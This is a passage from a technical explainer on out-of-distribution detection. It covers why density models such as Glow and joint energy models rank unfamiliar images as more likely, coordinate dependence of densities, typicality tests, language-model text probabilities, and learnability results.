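Both models gave a higher density to images from the unfamiliar dataset than to new images from their own training dataset. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per dimension means that a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

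A PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and a variational autoencoder had the same problem. Glow also gave house numbers a higher density than its training images when it was trained on faces or on ImageNet. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

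### Explanations for the failure

The volume term alone does not explain why Glow gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10. The first term of the formula was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still gave house numbers a higher density.

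They explain this by comparing the means and variances of the datasets. If two datasets have the same mean x₀, the difference between their average log-densities is approximately

½ · Tr[∇² ln p(x₀) · (Σ_OOD − Σ_normal)]

where Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix and ∇² ln p describes how the log-density curves around x₀. House numbers have a similar mean to CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For the constant-volume model, the curvature is negative whatever the network's weights are, so the formula predicts a higher density for the house numbers. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast will raise its density, and this happened when the team moved pixel values towards grey. They call the approximation crude, and the full derivation applies only to the constant-volume model.

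A simpler example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose normal inputs have independent measurements that follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. With one measurement, using low density to flag OOD inputs gives an AUROC of 0.43. With 3,072 measurements, the AUROC is practically zero. Saghir's distance scores for hateful tweets failed for the same reason. A better density estimate would not help in the bell-curve example, because the density is already exact.

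*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) summarises other explanations, which attribute the failure to image backgrounds, image complexity, and features that most image datasets share, such as local pixel patterns. Ruff and colleagues suggest that such low-level features dominate a flow's density partly because of the network's architecture. These explanations are compatible with the one based on variance, since a smooth image has both little contrast and pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

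Diffusion models, newer image generators that learn to remove noise from images, can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet, using a training loss related to the density as the anomaly score. It detected photographs of plants and animals as out of distribution fairly well but failed badly on textures. When the team added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset.

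Researchers also disagree about whether the failures come from poor density estimates or from density itself. Le Lan and Dinh describe a rival analysis based on the assumption that normal and OOD images never overlap. An exact density would then be zero for every house number, so the observed failures must come from poor estimates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the distributions overlap everywhere. This is a fair objection to relying on the support, but it does not show that the exact density of CIFAR-10 would rank house numbers above photographs. Nobody knows that density, so the experiments cannot fully separate the two explanations.

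### Density from a classifier's logits

A developer who wants both a classifier and a density can train one network for both. Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy model does this with the extra loss term described earlier, which makes the log-sum-exp of the logits represent ln p(x). The term requires samples from the model throughout training. Each sample starts from noise or, more often, from an earlier sample, and the program changes it in 20 small steps:

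x ← x + α · ∂LSE(x)/∂x + σ · noise

Here LSE is the log-sum-exp, so each step moves the image towards a higher estimated density, with some randomness. The samples therefore tend to end up where the model wrongly assigns a high density, which is where training should lower it.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores. The table gives AUROCs for three of their OOD datasets.

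| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Joint model, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, largest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, largest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The joint model's density detects out-of-distribution inputs much better than Glow's, but the joint model's class probabilities do even better on all three datasets. An ordinary classifier also beats the joint model's density on two of them.

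The density result is also hard to reproduce. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, trained the model twice with different random seeds. Accuracy was close to the original, at 92.9% and 92.5%, but the AUROCs on house numbers were 0.568 and 0.608. Each was the highest of seven checkpoints from its run, and half of the 14 checkpoints were below 0.5. In one run the AUROC moved above and below chance several times while accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

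All four of Knopov's runs, two of which used a different sampling method, eventually collapsed. The loss rose at least a thousandfold within one epoch (a pass through the training data). Grathwohl and colleagues had also reported that training often diverged and that they had to restart it with other settings.

Later methods make training more stable or replace the sampling steps with a generator. But *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested joint energy models almost only on images. Elflein studied energy-based models more generally, on both tabular data and images, and found that plain versions did not outperform other density estimators on most datasets.

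### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Even an exact probability density depends on how a developer records the inputs. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 cm. Every cube has the same density if the developer records side lengths, but recording the volumes of the same cubes gives a 3 cm cube one ninth of the density of a 1 cm cube. This is because a small increase in side length adds nine times as much volume at 3 cm as at 1 cm.

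In general, if an invertible function f converts x to z = f(x), the densities are related by

p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answers before and after such a conversion, since z contains the same information as x. Class probabilities meet this requirement because the coordinates do not affect how likely an image is to show a cat, but a density threshold does not meet it. The concentration assumption has the same weakness, because whether normal data occupy a "small" volume depends on how one measures volume.

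They prove that the effect can be as large as one likes. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and suppose p(x) is positive everywhere. For one-dimensional inputs, the new coordinate

z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

has a slope of p(x)/s(x), so its density is exactly s(x). With more dimensions, it is enough to change one coordinate in this way. If s is 1 everywhere, the new density is uniform. In the two-class example, x = 2 and x = 10 then have the same density, and a threshold cannot separate them.

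Choosing coordinates in which the data follow a standard distribution doesn't solve the problem. For data with at least two dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly. A flow that maps the distribution of photographs exactly to a bell curve could therefore place a particular anomaly near the centre.

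The proofs show that anyone who uses a density threshold needs a reason to trust the representation. This applies to pixel values too, because they also depend on choices, including how a camera responds to light and how software resizes the picture. But nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector in practice, and the proofs don't predict what happens with ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the reason for trusting a representation explicit by dividing the density by that of a background distribution. This gives the likelihood ratio from the previous section, and a plain density threshold corresponds to a uniform background.

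### High density and typicality

An input can also have a higher density than any normal input is likely to have. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of an ordinary sample. But the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, because the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1.

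A typicality test therefore flags densities that are too high as well as too low. It accepts an input only if

|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H, the entropy, is the average of −ln p(x) over normal inputs. The test rejects the centre. In the earlier example with 3,072 measurements, it also rejects the OOD inputs with a standard deviation of 0.8, which the density threshold accepted.

Li and colleagues object that this way of measuring typicality is one of many. In the same bell curve, an input whose measurements are all 1 is at the usual distance from the centre, so it counts as perfectly typical under this test. But its average measurement is 1, while the average for a random sample is almost always within 0.06 of zero. A test based on the average would reject this input and accept the centre. The typicality test also still depends on the coordinates, and if the density is uniform, it accepts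 every input.

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed another score based on typicality. They argue that the density should change rapidly around an isolated high-density point, so they use the length of the gradient of ln p(x) as the anomaly score. With their joint model, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83 on house numbers and from 0.67 to 0.82 on CIFAR-100. But the argument doesn't hold for the bell curve, where the gradient's length equals the distance from the centre, so the centre gets the most normal score. The improvement may be real, but it needs a different explanation.

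### A better fit can make a worse detector

Even in one dimension, the most accurate density model is not always the best detector. In Li and colleagues' example from the previous section, normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2. Suppose the model is a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 1 and a centre μ that can vary.

| Centre of the model, μ | AUROC |
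|---|---|
| Far below zero | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.92 |
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A model centred too far to the left detects OOD inputs better than the exact model because it assigns the lowest density to large values, where these OOD inputs lie. A model centred too far to the right does worse than the exact one, so a poor fit is not an advantage in itself. The best μ depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which we cannot learn from the normal data.

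The same conflict between fit and detection appeared with real images. The Gaussian models of ImageNet features described earlier detected ImageNet-OOD better when they fitted the normal data less well. Li and colleagues also trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

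A good density model includes details that are irrelevant to the detector's purpose, which is part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is about 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. An accurate model would rate almost any dog as more unusual than a cat, although a detector meant to flag other animals should treat dogs and cats alike. Grouping the breeds solves this, but only because the developer has decided that differences between breeds don't matter.

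### Probabilities of whole texts

A language model estimates the probability of its entire input as a by-product of its ordinary training. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a text with tokens x₁, …, x_T is the product

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_T|x₁, …, x_{T−1})

If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the text has a probability of 0.0001.

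Each factor comes from a softmax trained with cross-entropy, as in a classifier, but the classes are the possible tokens of the input itself. Together, the factors therefore give the probability of the whole input, whereas a spam classifier only has to predict a label for the message. The probabilities of all possible complete texts sum to one, so raising the probability of one text must lower that of others.

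The product is still an imperfect anomaly score. It shrinks with every token, so long texts look more unusual than short ones. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, but a probable text can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet it would be very suspicious. A text that repeats one predictable phrase could get a high probability in the same way. An ordinary-sounding request for something harmful could too, because probability measures how expected the words are.

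PixelCNN multiplies probabilities as a language model does, but over pixels instead of tokens, and it assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Language models may fail in the same way on text, but this result does not prove it, since tokens carry more meaning than single pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh note that their proofs for continuous inputs do not apply directly to discrete ones such as text. But similar problems can arise from how a developer divides the input into units. Texts with nearly the same meaning can have different probabilities depending on the choice of tokens or language.

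### When OOD detection can be learned

The failures above concern particular scores. Learning theory addresses the more general question of whether any method could succeed using normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a theory that they first published in 2022. They consider a set of possible problems, each of which combines a distribution of labelled normal inputs with a distribution of OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable for that set if some algorithm A, trained on a sample S of n normal examples, satisfies

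E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every problem in the set, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. R is the average loss on a mixture of normal and OOD inputs, with all OOD inputs treated as one extra class. The second term is the lowest loss that any classifier h in the chosen family could achieve. A parallel definition uses the AUROC instead of the loss.

For ordinary classification, suitable families of classifiers are learnable whatever the distribution of the data. Fang and colleagues prove that this is not true of OOD detection. If an algorithm must handle every possible detection problem, normal and OOD inputs will overlap in some of them, and under the conditions of their theorems no algorithm can succeed on every problem.

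As the previous section showed, the ideal detector's decision about an input can depend on how OOD inputs are distributed. The training data are the same either way, so an algorithm cannot use them to determine which decision is right, and more normal data do not help.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough to make OOD detection learnable. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. When the set is finite, an algorithm with enough data will have seen nearly every possible normal input and can reject anything else. Digital photographs are finite in this sense, but there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical value for a system that has to learn from examples.

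More useful conditions restrict the problems being considered. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable in terms of the loss exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each normal distribution, one classifier must be close to the best possible for all the OOD distributions that could accompany it. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from the normal ones in content and style, which fits the better results on many far-OOD tests. They also advise against expecting a single algorithm to work everywhere.

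Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of the negative results depend on a strict definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which a single rate, ε(n), holds for every problem in the set. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to differ from problem to problem. Garov and Chaudhuri also provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

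For example, suppose normal inputs fill an interval and a gap separates them from all OOD inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs close to a training example can eventually succeed for any fixed gap, if it becomes stricter as data accumulate. But no single sample size is enough for every gap, because the gap can always be smaller. A developer who doesn't know the size of the gap therefore can't tell whether the current dataset is large enough.
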